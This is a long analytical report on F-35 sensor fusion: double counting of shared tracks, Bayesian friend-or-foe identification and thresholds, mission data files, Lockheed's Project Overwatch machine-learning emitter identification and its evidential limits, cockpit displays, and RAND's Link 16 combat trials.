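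If aircraft B also has its own measurement, it may combine that with aircraft A's estimate before sending the result back. The report then contains both new evidence and evidence A already had, and A can't separate them unless B reports what it combined. Two aircraft can also have the same error without exchanging data. If both assume that a target is flying straight and it turns, both tracks will lag on the same side.

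Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997, is a cautious way to combine estimates when nobody knows how much evidence they share. It calculates the combined covariance P from the two original covariances, P₁ and P₂:

P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1−ω)P₂⁻¹

The weight ω is between zero and one, and the software usually chooses the value that makes the combined uncertainty smallest. The combined position uses the same weights:

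x = P[ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1−ω)P₂⁻¹x₂]

The two weights, ω and 1 − ω, add up to one, so two copies of an estimate count as one. If two estimates each have a stated error of 100 metres, the combined estimate also has a stated error of 100 metres, whatever the value of ω. If neither original covariance understates the error, the combined covariance will not understate it either, however much evidence the estimates share.

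However, covariance intersection also ignores some real improvement in accuracy. If the two 100-metre estimates were independent, the correct answer would be 71 metres, but covariance intersection would still give 100. The loss is smaller when the estimates are precise in different directions. For the two radars viewing a target at right angles, covariance intersection gives about 71 metres in both directions, compared with 50 metres for the ordinary method. An engineer would therefore prefer to know where each piece of evidence came from, and use covariance intersection when that is impossible.

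### What the F-35 sends and what it keeps

The F-35 guards against double counting mainly by sending out only data from its own sensors. In his conference talk, as Aviation Today reported it, Thomas Frey called these Tier 1 data and distinguished them from Tier 3 data, which also include reports from others. Frey called those outside reports "rumors". An F-35 uses both kinds of data for its own display.

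In the earlier example, B would show A's track to its pilot but would not send it back to A. If B's own radar then detected the target, B would send only that result, and A could treat it as new evidence. First-hand data also let each aircraft's software combine the reports to suit that aircraft's situation.

The rule works well against simple loops but doesn't prevent all double counting. B's track contains all the measurements B has made of the target so far, so two reports sent a second apart contain mostly the same evidence. If A's software treated every report as a new measurement, it would count that evidence repeatedly. It could instead replace B's previous report with the latest one, or request only the new measurements. Neither Frey nor Lemons and colleagues explain which method the F-35 uses.

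Other units may also follow different rules. An early-warning aircraft on Link 16 could combine an F-35's report with its own radar data and send the resulting track to everyone, including that F-35. The F-35 could then receive its own evidence back under another unit's name, even though it had sent only first-hand data. This is an inference from how the links work, and Lockheed may not have made all the protections public.

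Frey said that blind-firing missiles using shared target data had worked in tests. If so, a pilot can attack a target that another aircraft is tracking and keep their own radar off. The article doesn't say how many missiles the testers fired or how many other aircraft were nearby. A successful shot shows that the shared position was accurate enough for a missile, but it is weak evidence that the system would identify the target correctly in a confused fight.

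### What testing has found

The F-35's main development phase, which included a late effort to reduce display clutter, ended in April 2018. Lemons and colleagues describe what the engineers were trying to do but don't say how many false or duplicate tracks there were before and after that effort.

The formal operational tests that followed should have shown whether the work succeeded. DOT&E (2024) reported the results in a classified assessment, and POGO obtained a redacted version through a freedom of information request. Censors had removed the overall conclusions, and many pages were out of order, according to POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions*.

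After simulator missions, pilots rated the aircraft from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 6 (completely acceptable) on several questions about the shared picture. These included how well they could keep track of other F-35s in the same MADL group, whether combat identification supported the mission, and how well the aircraft worked with others over Link 16. The testers collected 337 completed surveys, but the released text includes only the questions, not the ratings. Pilots flew the scored missions in 2023, but the simulator used the software version with which formal testing began in 2018.

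The tests had some publicly known limits that matter for judging claims about the shared picture. Testers couldn't fire real missiles at the aircraft in the flight trials, so a computer model created missile tracks and put them on the pilots' displays. The model assumed perfect tracking and could even produce a radar track while the aircraft's radar was on standby. DOT&E judged that the simulated warnings were very probably much better than those the aircraft would produce in combat, and that this sometimes skewed the results in the F-35's favour.

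The testers also had little chance to study F-35s defending airspace alongside older fighters, where Link 16 matters most because the older aircraft can't use MADL. They added three trials that each paired two F-35s with four older fighters, but only two of those trials were valid. In trials against ships, the Navy didn't provide the ships' true positions, so analysts couldn't precisely check the F-35s' picture against reality or fully diagnose the problems they saw.

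Later public reports do not settle the question. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, which covers the 2024 fiscal year, omits the classified results on combat effectiveness. It reports that the team tried to assess MADL's resistance to cyberattack but did not finish because of the condition of the test equipment. This gap is significant because a false track that entered through a trusted link could reach every aircraft in the group.

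The 2024 report also says that testers halted work on the latest software for most of the fleet in February 2024 because of poor stability and two deficiencies in the most severe category. DOT&E found that six of the deficiency reports from the 2025 fiscal year were in the same category. The programme had planned three iterations of this software but needed at least 13. The newest iteration was more stable, and its full operational testing began in September 2025.

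The public reports don't say whether Lockheed fixed the duplicate tracks or whether pilots still see them. It is reasonable to expect some improvement, given how much work went into the problem. But the 2024 assessment says that later software changes often disrupted functions that had worked, so even a successful repair in 2018 would need retesting in each new version. The office doesn't say how many of the faults it still reports publicly, such as the in-flight resets, affect fusion.

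### How a wrong label spreads

A datalink passes on a wrong identity as easily as a correct one. If aircraft A labels a friendly aircraft as hostile, the pilot of aircraft B may see that label within seconds, perhaps on a target that B's own sensors have never detected. B can check the target's position when its radar finds it, but confirming the position does not correct the label.

Agreement between aircraft can also be misleading. Suppose that two F-35s each identify a radar as an enemy type, that each identification is right 90% of the time, and that friend and enemy were equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent, their agreement raises the chance that the radar is an enemy's to nearly 99%. But US F-35s get their mission data files from the same laboratory. If the file contains a wrong entry for that radar, both aircraft will make the same mistake, and the second identification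 adds almost no evidence. Sending only Tier 1 data doesn't prevent this, because both aircraft detected the radar themselves.

A pilot who doubts a label may radio a controller and ask them to DECLARE the contact's identity. If the controller's screen shows a label that the pilot's own aircraft sent over Link 16, the answer will sound like confirmation from a second source. The pilot would have to ask what the identification is based on, and may not have time to do so in a fast engagement.

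A wrong label can take longer to correct than to spread. If A changes its label after a closer look, the correction has to reach every aircraft that received the first one, and their software has to attach it to the right track. If B has created a duplicate track, one symbol may change to friendly while the other stays hostile. Losing the links is also dangerous because correct labels stop arriving. The cruiser USS Gettysburg had degraded links when it shot down a US Navy fighter in December 2024.

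## How a track is labelled friend or foe

Combat identification means establishing whether a track is friendly, hostile or neutral, and what type it is, well enough to decide whether to fire. No sensor measures hostility directly, so software or a crew has to infer it from evidence before aircraft pass the label to each other. A friendly aircraft can accidentally produce almost any of the evidence that points to an enemy.

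The law of armed conflict requires a reasonable belief that a target is military, according to NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC). Commanders often demand more certainty. In Iraq in 2003, the coalition required positive identification (PID), which it defined as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". Staffs often give crews a "PID matrix", a table of the combinations of evidence that are sufficient in that operation, to help them apply such a standard in the cockpit.

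### The evidence for identity

A correct IFF reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a friendly aircraft may fail to reply for many reasons. Its transponder may be broken, its crew may have loaded yesterday's code, its wing may block the antenna in a turn, or the equipment that sent the query may be faulty. A missing reply therefore never proves that an aircraft is hostile, and the more often friendly aircraft fail to reply, the weaker the evidence is.

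A radar can sometimes recognise an aircraft's type from its echo. Engineers call this non-cooperative target recognition because it doesn't need a reply from the target. One method looks for the rapid flicker that spinning engine blades add to the echo, and works best when the radar beam can reach into the engine. Another measures how strongly the aircraft reflects the signal at each point along its length. A signal 500 megahertz wide can separate parts 30 centimetres apart, so the profile of a 15-metre fighter seen nose-on has about 50 points. The profile changes as the aircraft turns, so the software needs reference profiles from many angles. Adding new aircraft types to such a classifier is still a research problem, and *P-SER* (2026) proposes one method. An aircraft's type may not show which side it is on, since Russia and Ukraine, for example, both fly the Su-27.

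Matching a contact's radar signals to the mission data file can also suggest its type, but may not show which side it is on if both sides have bought the same radar.

An aircraft's place of origin can help identify it as hostile if someone has tracked it since it took off from an enemy base. The track must be unbroken, because a swap with another aircraft's track would attach the evidence of origin to the wrong aircraft.

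Flight behaviour covers hostile acts and compliance with airspace procedures, which set the corridors, heights and speeds for friendly aircraft. A damaged friendly bomber taking the shortest way home may break all these procedures.

Finally, a label can arrive by datalink, and the receiving pilot may not know which of the kinds of evidence above it rests on. Coalition pilots face a further problem because, according to JAPCC, nations usually keep the confidence levels of their electronic identifications secret. During NATO's 2011 campaign in Libya, national officers could veto missions by their own country's aircraft. JAPCC expects officers in that role to ask how an F-35 produced its results, and to hold their aircraft back if nobody can tell them.

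### A worked example

Bayes' theorem gives a way to combine these pieces of evidence. It multiplies the odds that a contact is hostile by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often hostile aircraft produce the evidence than friendly ones do:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | hostile) / P(evidence | friendly)

Suppose, for illustration, that one contact in ten is hostile and the rest are friendly, that 5% of friendly aircraft fail to answer IFF, and that hostile aircraft never answer. Of 1,000 contacts, all 100 hostile aircraft and 45 of the 900 friendly ones would fail to answer. Of those 145 aircraft, 69% would be hostile and 31% friendly.

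Now suppose that the receivers match the contact's radar to an enemy type, and that 90% of hostile aircraft but only 5% of friendly ones would produce this match. About 90 hostile aircraft and two friendly ones would match, so the probability that the contact is hostile rises to 97.6%. If the software labels contacts hostile above 95%, it will label this one hostile.

Suppose instead that 30% of friendly aircraft fail to answer, perhaps because several squadrons loaded the wrong codes that morning. Then 270 friendly aircraft are silent, and about 13 or 14 of them also produce the radar match. The same evidence now gives an 87% probability that the contact is hostile, so it stays below the threshold. Nothing about the contact has changed, but its label depends on how well other crews looked after their transponders. The software can't observe that, so someone has to estimate it.

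The starting share of hostile aircraft is also an estimate, and it matters just as much:

| Share of contacts that are hostile | Probability of hostile if 5% of friends fail to answer | Probability of hostile if 30% fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 97.6% | 87.0% |
| 1 in 20 | just under 95% | 75.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 78.4% | 37.7% |

The share of contacts that are hostile can change quickly. If an air force destroys most of the enemy's aircraft in the first few days, the share might fall from one in ten to one in a hundred. Software that still used the original figure would report a 97.6% probability that a contact was hostile when the true probability was 78%, and more than a fifth of the aircraft it labelled hostile on this evidence would be friendly.

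The multiplication also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent of each other once the aircraft's true identity is known. If a datalink report repeats the radar match from the pilot's own receivers and the software counts it twice, the 87% in the example rises to 99.2% without any new evidence.

Two pieces of evidence can be missing for the same reason too. Suppose that 5% of friendly aircraft fail to answer IFF and 5% fail to report their position by datalink. If the failures were independent, only one friendly aircraft in 400 would have both failures, and a contact that sent neither signal would be 97.8% likely to be hostile. If a single electrical fault always caused both failures, the correct figure would still be 69%. The software could then label a friendly aircraft hostile without any positive evidence that it was an enemy.

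*Combat Air Identification Fusion Algorithm (CAIFA)* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2003) describes a prototype for the US Navy's research office. The prototype used Bayesian updating to estimate an aircraft's allegiance, nationality, type and intent. Lemons and colleagues don't explain how the F-35 combines evidence about an aircraft's identity.

### Choosing a threshold

A threshold of 95% is really a judgement about two mistakes. If C₁ is the cost of calling a friendly aircraft hostile and C₂ is the cost of failing to call a hostile one hostile, the cheaper choice is to declare it hostile when:

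P(hostile) / P(friendly) > C₁ / C₂

Anyone who sets the threshold for labelling a track hostile at 95% probability, or odds of 19 to 1, is treating the mistake of labelling a harmless aircraft hostile as 19 times as bad as the mistake of failing to label an enemy hostile. A commander defending a city from bombers might choose a lower ratio than one patrolling near airliners.

Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, a paper for a Pentagon air and missile defence office, worked through this problem with invented figures for several sources. The last column of this table follows from his figures:

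| Evidence | Share of hostile aircraft that produce it | Share of friendly aircraft that produce it | Odds of hostile multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No IFF reply | 90% | 40% | 2.25 |
| Radar echo indicates hostile | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| Datalink report indicates hostile | 20% | 5% | 4 |
| Visual observer reports hostile | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Breaks airspace procedures | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Hostile place of origin | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
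| Hostile action | 40% | 5% | 8 |

Ralston first used only IFF, the radar echo, the datalink and the visual observer, in a case where one contact in ten was hostile. Given the penalties he assumed for wrong labels, the evidence had to multiply the odds that a target was hostile by at least 81 before the system declared it hostile. The system did so for only 13% of the hostile aircraft. It gave most of the rest a weaker label, "unknown-assume enemy", which would not normally lead to an attack. It also labelled 0.06% of the friendly aircraft hostile.

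Ralston's figures imply, though he doesn't say so, that the system in his example would never declare an aircraft hostile beyond visual range. The strongest possible evidence from IFF, the radar echo and the datalink multiplies the odds that the aircraft is hostile by 54, which is not enough without the visual observer. Adding evidence that the aircraft broke airspace procedures raises the figure to 135, which is enough. Additional independent sources can therefore help a great deal even if each is mediocre. When Ralston added the last three sources in the table and adjusted the threshold so that half of the hostile aircraft were declared hostile, the share of friendly aircraft wrongly declared hostile fell from about 1% to about 0.2%.

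When only one contact in a hundred was hostile, the rule with the lowest expected loss for his original four sources was never to declare a target hostile. An air force can reach that ratio by winning, and it would then need better evidence to keep shooting safely.

Ralston assumed that his sources were independent, though he acknowledged that a datalink label may come from an earlier reading by a similar sensor. He thought that measuring how each source performs would be the hardest part, since performance varies with range, height and viewing angle.

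### The F-35's ROE assistant

Crews have traditionally used rules stated in words rather than calculated probabilities. In Ralston's example, a crew may engage only if a visual observer or the radar echo indicates that the target is hostile, and neither IFF nor the command network indicates that it is friendly. JAPCC calls it manual electronic identification when the crew checks the evidence against the rule, and autonomous identification when a computer reaches the conclusion with algorithms that the manufacturer, or sometimes the operator, has programmed.

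The F-35 has a function that checks evidence against a rule the pilot can program. Lemons and colleagues call it the ROE (rules of engagement) assistant and describe it in a single sentence. The identification software evaluates the rule to determine when the "sensing states and confidences" required for a declaration have been met, then stores the result with the track's position and identity.

A hypothetical rule might require no valid IFF reply, an emitter match to an enemy type with at least 90% confidence, and no friendly position report nearby. The software would check each track against these conditions as new data arrived and mark any track that met them all as having met the rule. The pilot would then not have to check a PID matrix by hand during a fight, when stress could cause them to miss a condition.

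Much else about the function isn't public. Lemons and colleagues don't say whether pilots program the rule before take-off, in flight or both, what conditions it can contain, or who approves it. They also don't describe what the pilot sees when a track meets the rule, or whether the display shows which evidence satisfied each condition. Nothing in their description suggests that the assistant can fire a weapon. It reports that a track meets conditions that people chose, and the pilot still has to decide whether to attack.

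The meaning of "confidence" here is also unclear. A figure of 95% could be the probability that the aircraft is hostile, taking into account the share of hostile aircraft in the area, or it could mean only that a signal closely resembles a library entry. In the second case, a contact could pass the rule with the same confidence on the tenth day of a war as on the first, even though far fewer contacts are hostile by then.

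A checklist has a similar weakness. In the worked example, the contact meets the conditions "no IFF reply" and "matches an enemy radar", so the checklist would label it hostile whether 5% or 30% of friendly aircraft fail to reply. But the probability that it is hostile is 97.6% in the first case and 87% in the second. Whoever writes the checklist has to allow for such changes in the failure rate.

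### How mission data files work and change

The emitter match in these examples depends on the mission data file. The aircraft's receivers measure the frequency, duration and timing of each radar pulse. Because pulses from several radars arrive mixed together, software first sorts them into sequences that each seem to come from one emitter. It then compares each sequence with the descriptions in the file.

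The descriptions of two radars can overlap. In an invented example, an enemy radar uses frequencies from 9.2 to 9.6 gigahertz and sends a pulse every 400 to 600 microseconds, while a friendly radar uses 9.4 to 9.8 gigahertz and sends one every 500 to 700 microseconds. A signal at 9.5 gigahertz with a pulse every 550 microseconds fits both. Modern radars make the problem worse because software controls their signals. *BladeSEI* (White, Jones and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a radar can change its settings from one pulse to the next, and that one transmitter could imitate several radars.

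A known radar can also behave in a new way. *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* (Trevithick, 2026) relays an account by Colonel Craig Andrle, who commanded an F-35 wing that patrolled NATO's eastern flank after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The pilots knew from intelligence that a Russian SA-20 air defence system was in the area, but the aircraft did not identify its radar as an SA-20's. Andrle thought the radar might be using a war reserve mode, which a military avoids in peacetime so that opponents can't record it. The F-35 flagged the signal, and specialists updated the data and loaded it back into the aircraft.

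If the software fails to identify a threat, the pilot is in danger, but an attack on a friend is unlikely. If it wrongly matches a friendly radar to an enemy one, the pilot could attack a friend. When specialists widen an enemy radar's library entry to catch unusual modes, they reduce the first risk but increase the second.

The US Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing in Florida receives recordings of new signals from around the world, analyses them and sends out updated files. This can take months for older aircraft, but the wing can do it in hours for a growing number of systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts*, which gives no figure for the F-35. DOT&E's 2025 report doesn't cover the quality of the files.

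### Project Overwatch

On 23 February 2026 Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that, in a test called Project Overwatch, it had flown an F-35 from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada with a machine-learning model that identifies emitters. According to the announcement, the model resolved ambiguities among emitters and showed the pilot an independent combat identification, the first time a tactical AI model had done this in flight. Engineers then labelled new emitters with an automated tool, retrained the model on the ground "within minutes" and loaded it for the next flight.

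The existing identification system kept running. A Lockheed spokesperson told Trevithick that the pilot saw both systems' results in the same format. The Jerusalem Post reported that the pilot would remain entirely responsible for the final decision.

"Independent" probably means that the model made its identification separately from the existing software. Both would still have relied on signals from the same aircraft's antennas, so a weak or deceptive signal could cause errors in both. Lockheed hasn't explained what happens if the two identifications differ, or whether the model's identification can satisfy a condition in the ROE assistant.

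The retraining could be an advantage, since an enemy would gain less time by changing radar modes. But "within minutes" covers only part of the process. Trevithick notes that nobody has published how long it took to get the data to the engineers and the new model back to the aircraft. The automated labelling tool could also introduce errors. If it labelled a friendly emitter as an enemy, the retrained model used on the next flight would include that mistake.

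Lockheed didn't report how many emitters the model was tested on, how many were new to it, or how often it was wrong. Breaking Defense reported that the company paid for the work itself, and Trimble's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-Trained Fix For F-35 Combat ID* describes a company-led demonstration. The announcement is good evidence that the model can run on the aircraft and that its identifications can reach the pilot's display, but very weak evidence that they are reliable.

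### What accuracy on unfamiliar emitters would require

An ordinary classifier, called a closed-set classifier, has to choose from the types in its training data. If it was trained on 12 radar types and receives a signal from a thirteenth, it still labels the signal as one of the 12, sometimes with high confidence. In open-set recognition, the classifier must identify the known types correctly and label everything else "unknown". *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) defines this task formally for drone signals.

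A single accuracy figure can't describe both how often the model names known emitters correctly and how often it mistakes an unknown emitter for a known one, so a developer would have to report at least these two rates separately. For combat, the rate at which the model labels friendly emitters as enemy matters most, because that mistake can contribute to an attack on friendly forces.

A system can score well overall and still accept many unknown signals as known ones. *IriSig-Spoof* (2026) tested whether software could recognise individual satellites by their signals and reject imitations. The best method for rejecting imitations scored 0.97 on a common measure, the probability that it rates a random unknown signal as stranger than a random known one. At the threshold the researchers chose, it still accepted 14% of the unknown signals as real satellites.

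The effect of that 14% depends on how many emitters are unknown. If a classifier with the same rejection rate accepts 95% of known emitters, and one emitter in ten is unknown, about 1.6% of the emitters it accepts are unknown. If half of all emitters are unknown, as might happen when an enemy first switches to war reserve modes and pilots most need the classifier, the figure rises to about 13%.

Weak signals also make emitters harder to identify. White and colleagues recorded radar pulses from 12 radios of the same model and trained networks to tell them apart. When the signal was about 300 times as strong as the noise, the best network scored above 0.98 out of 1. When it was ten times as strong, the score fell to 0.71 for one kind of pulse and 0.57 for the other, and when signal and noise were equal, the network did little better than guessing. For a given radar, moving about five and a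 half times farther away weakens the signal from 300 times the noise to ten times.

These scores come from one receiver channel in one recording session, with no unfamiliar transmitters. The team also decided when to stop training by checking the test pulses, which tends to inflate the scores. Telling apart 12 copies of one radio is harder than telling apart most types of radar, so the scores don't predict how Overwatch would perform. They are still a good reason for developers to report accuracy separately for strong and weak signals.

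Results from one day or one receiver may not carry over to another. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* tested methods for rejecting unfamiliar ships' transmitters, and the best scored 0.986 within a session and 0.956 at least ten days later, on the same measure as the satellite test. The same-session and later tests used different ships, so time may not explain the whole difference. In *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-Anchored Joint Adaptation*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied rejection thresholds set on one receiver and used on another. The second receiver distorts signals differently, so the software may reject known devices and accept unknown ones. In the main test with WiFi devices, their method accepted 4.7% of unknown devices at a setting that kept 90% of known ones. The method needed a few labelled samples recorded on the new receiver.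 Collecting such samples of an enemy radar for every F-35 would be hard.

A classifier can avoid some errors by rejecting doubtful predictions. Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *ELC*, built a radar classifier that does this by estimating its own uncertainty. On simulated pulses buried in noise, this improved the share of correct answers by up to 46%. That share counts only the pulses the classifier accepted. A classifier that is nearly always right may still be of little use in a fight if it accepts only one pulse in twenty, so a developer would also have to report how many pulses it rejected.

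Fast retraining on new signals can also make a network lose its ability to recognise old ones. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), the same three researchers compared 18 methods of preventing this, using 54 radar waveforms. A simple remedy is to mix stored examples of old signals into the new training. This closed only about half the gap between the lower and upper practical limits on performance when the classifier had to choose among all the waveforms it had learned, as it would in an aircraft.

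A convincing test would therefore leave some emitter types out of training. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) does this with drones, training on 18 types and keeping six for the test. To show with 95% confidence that a model mislabels fewer than 1% of friendly emitters, testers would also need about 300 independent trials without an error. After retraining, they would have to repeat the trials for both old and new emitters, because the earlier results apply only to the previous version of the model. Lockheed doesn't mention any such check between the retraining and the next flight in its announcement.

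## What the pilot sees and how the decision to shoot changes

An F-35 pilot sees each track as a small coloured shape. Supporters of fusion claim that this picture helps a pilot decide faster, shoot earlier or more often, and tell friends from enemies more reliably. The evidence for these effects is very uneven, so it makes sense to test them separately.

### The displays

Most of the F-35's instrument panel is one touchscreen, about 20 by 50 centimetres, which the pilot can divide into windows. The largest window is the tactical situation display, which shows the fused tracks. Skaff describes its main symbols: a red diamond for a foe, a green circle for a friend and a yellow square for a suspect. Because each symbol also has its own shape, a pilot who can't make out the colour can still read it. All three versions of the F-35 use the same symbols in every country that flies them. Symbols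 varied between older fighters, which made misunderstandings more likely when their pilots talked to each other.

A display like this hides small distances. If the window is 25 centimetres wide and covers 200 kilometres, one millimetre stands for 800 metres, and a symbol five millimetres across covers four kilometres. The 700-metre sideways radar error in the earlier example would be less than a millimetre on the screen, and the symbols for two fighters 300 metres apart would overlap almost completely. Zooming in would separate them only if the software had kept a separate track for each fighter.

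The helmet display replaces the head-up display of older fighters and puts flight data and symbols in front of both eyes. It can also show the picture from the infrared cameras around the aircraft, so the pilot can in effect look through the cockpit floor. According to Lemons and colleagues, the image has only one colour, so symbols in the helmet can't rely on red and green. The helmet is little help in identifying a distant aircraft. Its view is about 40 degrees wide and 1,280 pixels across, so at 80 kilometres one pixel covers about 44 metres, about three times the length of a 15-metre fighter. At ten kilometres, the same fighter would be less than three pixels long.

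Monessa Balzhiser, a Lockheed pilot, says in The National Interest's *Sensor Fusion* that pilots can declutter the display by removing items. She adds that the challenge then becomes how well they can process a large amount of constantly changing data.

The control that isolates one sensor's tracks could help a pilot who doubts a symbol, for instance by showing whether the radar has detected the object at all. Test pilots use this control, but SLDinfo's *The F-35 Combat Systems Fusion "Engine"* (2012) doesn't say whether squadron pilots use it in a fight. The control also doesn't show why the software judged an object hostile, and a pilot has to suspect a problem before using it.

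### What a symbol leaves out

The F-35's software assigns a confidence level to each track's identity, but the three basic symbols sort all tracks into only a few groups. Suppose the software draws a red diamond whenever it calculates at least a 95% chance that a track is hostile. The pilot would then see the same ten red diamonds whether the chance for each track was 99.9% or 95%. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten is not hostile is about 1% in the first case and 40% in the second.

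Tracks at 94.9% and 95.1%, on either side of the threshold, have almost the same evidence behind them but get different symbols. A small change in the data can turn a square into a diamond, and the pilot may mistake this for an important discovery.

The software also applies the same threshold in every situation, although the right threshold depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If the software draws everything from 50% to 95% as a yellow square, a pilot who could reasonably fire at 90% can't tell from the symbol whether the figure is 55% or 90%.

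When the number disappears, so does other information, including what kind of evidence supports the identity, how old that evidence is, and whether a different identity was nearly as likely.

The display would probably be more useful if it showed the evidence when the pilot selected a track than if it printed a percentage beside every track. A pilot with 35 tracks couldn't read every percentage in a fight, and could trust an exact figure too much if it rested on a poor estimate of how many friendly transponders had failed. The F-35 may show evidence this way, but public descriptions of its display don't cover it. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how F-35 pilots' decisions change when they see the confidence or the evidence as well as the symbol.

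### The steps of an attack

*Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005), by Daniel Gonzales and three colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, gives an example of an attack beyond visual range in which four friendly fighters face four opponents. An AWACS, a large aircraft with a powerful radar and a crew of controllers, supports the friendly side. The friendly fighters' own radars have detected two of the opponents. Only the AWACS has detected the other two, which are farther away.

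If two sides are 80 kilometres apart and each flies toward the other at 250 metres per second, they will meet in 160 seconds. Pilots who want to fire at 40 kilometres have 80 seconds for everything they must do before the shot.

The pilots begin by detecting the opponents. In a cockpit with separate displays, each pilot sets the radar's search pattern and relies on the radio for anything outside it. RAND estimates that a controller can pass on about three tracks every ten seconds by voice. The example has nine aircraft, counting the AWACS, so one full round of reports takes 30 seconds. RAND treats a spoken position as nearly useless after ten seconds because the aircraft has moved too far, so voice alone can never give the pilots a complete and current picture.

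Link 16 removes this bottleneck, since it has 128 time slots per second and each can carry one track. A fusion engine then merges the reports with the aircraft's own tracks and directs the sensors itself. Some delay remains in either case because the AWACS radar takes ten seconds to turn once, and a fighter flying at 250 metres per second covers 2.5 kilometres in that time.

The flight leader next decides whether to engage, based on the mission, the remaining fuel, the number of opponents and the chance that others are nearby. With separate displays, the leader has to combine information from several screens and radio calls while flying. A fused display shows the known opponents in one place, but the leader still has to judge whether the mission justifies the risk.

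The pilots then divide the targets among themselves, which they call sorting. If each of the four chose a target at random, they would have only a 9% chance of covering all four opponents, and on average more than one opponent would be left untargeted. Crews without a shared display avoid this by describing the enemy formation over the radio and agreeing who takes which part. Pilots in a flight of F-35s can refer to tracks they all see. Skaff points out that the newest pilot gets the same picture as a leader with 1,000 hours in the aircraft, though he admits that the two will not read it equally well.

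Identifying a contact usually takes several sources. In older cockpits, the crew sends an IFF query, looks at the radar warning display and asks a controller to declare the contact. Fusion does much of this work continuously, for all tracks at once. This saves the pilot time, but the pilot may act on the displayed symbol without checking anything else, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

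To check the rules of engagement (ROE), the crew has to know the target's identity, whether it is in an area where they may fire, and whether a friendly aircraft is close to it. A pilot with separate displays compares the evidence with a memorised matrix, while the F-35's ROE assistant can do part of that comparison. A fused display should also make it easier to see a friendly aircraft near the target, if that aircraft has a track and the right label.

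Before firing, the pilot has to judge whether the missile can reach the target. The missile's range depends on the speed and height of both aircraft and on what the target does next. The F-35's fusion engine sends its track of the target to the fire control software, so the pilot doesn't have to obtain a separate radar lock by hand. A better track lets the pilot fire from farther away with some confidence.

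The attack continues after launch. A missile that averages 1,000 metres per second takes about 32 seconds to reach a target that is 40 kilometres away and approaching. The target flies eight kilometres in that time and may turn. A fighter that launched the older Sparrow missile had to keep its radar on the target until impact. AMRAAM, the newer missile that F-35s carry, uses its own small radar for the last part of the flight, but at long range it needs updates on the target's position until then.

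With separate displays, the pilot supports the missile by keeping the target within the radar's view, which limits how far the fighter can turn away from danger. A fusion engine can continue the track with data from another sensor or aircraft, giving the pilot more freedom to turn. But if the engine swaps two tracks after launch, the missile could receive updates about the wrong aircraft.

### Faster decisions

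The best-known claim about speed is Lockheed test pilot McLaren's ten-minute comparison of the F-16 and the F-35. In Laird's version, the F-16 pilot spends eight of the ten minutes building a picture of the situation and preparing, which leaves two for the mission, while the F-35 pilot has nine.

The time budget assumes that the pilot has ten minutes. In a head-on fight at a combined 500 metres per second, two aircraft cover 300 kilometres in that time, which is far beyond the range at which most fighters detect each other. The closing distance limits the time to decide, whatever display the pilot has. A pilot with a poor picture of the situation may shoot or turn away just as early, but knowing less. Fusion could therefore greatly improve the decision without making it earlier.

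RAND's interviews suggest that Link 16 saved pilots time. Pilots using voice radio had to listen to each report, mentally turn it into a position and course, and predict where the aircraft would go, while more reports arrived. They described this as slow, tiring and prone to error. With Link 16, the display did that work. The time saved was especially valuable to wingmen, who had previously spent nearly all their time gathering information and guarding the leader.

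This evidence is limited. RAND formally interviewed only two pilots, one of whom had been a key participant in the trials, and discussed its findings with four more. It had no measurements of how long either group in the trials took to decide. The pilots it spoke to were also comparing voice radio with a datalink display, so their accounts can't be used to estimate how much additional time a fusion engine saves.

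Pilots can sometimes decide quickly without an elaborate display. *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* (Stillion, 2015) describes an engagement on the first day of the 1991 Gulf War. Mark Fox, a US Navy pilot, was on his way to bomb an Iraqi airfield when the crew of a radar aircraft warned his flight by radio that two MiG-21s were 28 kilometres ahead. At their combined speed, the two groups were 45 seconds apart. Within 20 seconds of the warning, Fox and another pilot had each shot down a MiG. With only two enemies, both directly ahead, one accurate radio call was enough. Fusion probably saves the most time when there are many aircraft and the reports conflict.

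### More shots and earlier ones

The strongest evidence that a shared picture changes the outcome of air combat comes from US Air Force trials that RAND analysed. In the mid-1990s, at the request of Congress, the Air Force compared F-15s with only voice radio to F-15s that also had Link 16. The pilots flew more than 12,000 training sorties, by day and by night, in fights ranging from two against two to eight against 16. An AWACS supported both groups. Their opponents had only voice radio, and their capability stayed the same throughout.

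The kill ratio is the number of opponents that the F-15s "destroyed" for each F-15 they lost:

| | Voice radio only | Voice radio and Link 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 to 1 | 8.11 to 1 |
| Night | 3.62 to 1 | 9.40 to 1 |

With only voice radio, the F-15s lost about 32 aircraft for every 100 opponents they destroyed by day, and about 28 by night. With Link 16, they lost about 12 by day and about 11 by night. Few comparisons in this field are as large or as direct, and the datalink probably accounts for much of the difference.

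But the ratios don't show whether the pilots fired more often or from how far away. A force that destroyed the same number of opponents but lost 62% fewer aircraft would produce the same daytime improvement.

RAND concluded from the interviews that pilots with Link 16 could fit more engagements into the same period because they quickly saw the best route to the next target. Leaders could use wingmen as attackers, which in principle doubled the number of shooters. Pilots could use a target track from another aircraft to get into a good position before their own radars detected the target. They could also set ambushes, in which one fighter chased an opponent toward others waiting with their radars off.

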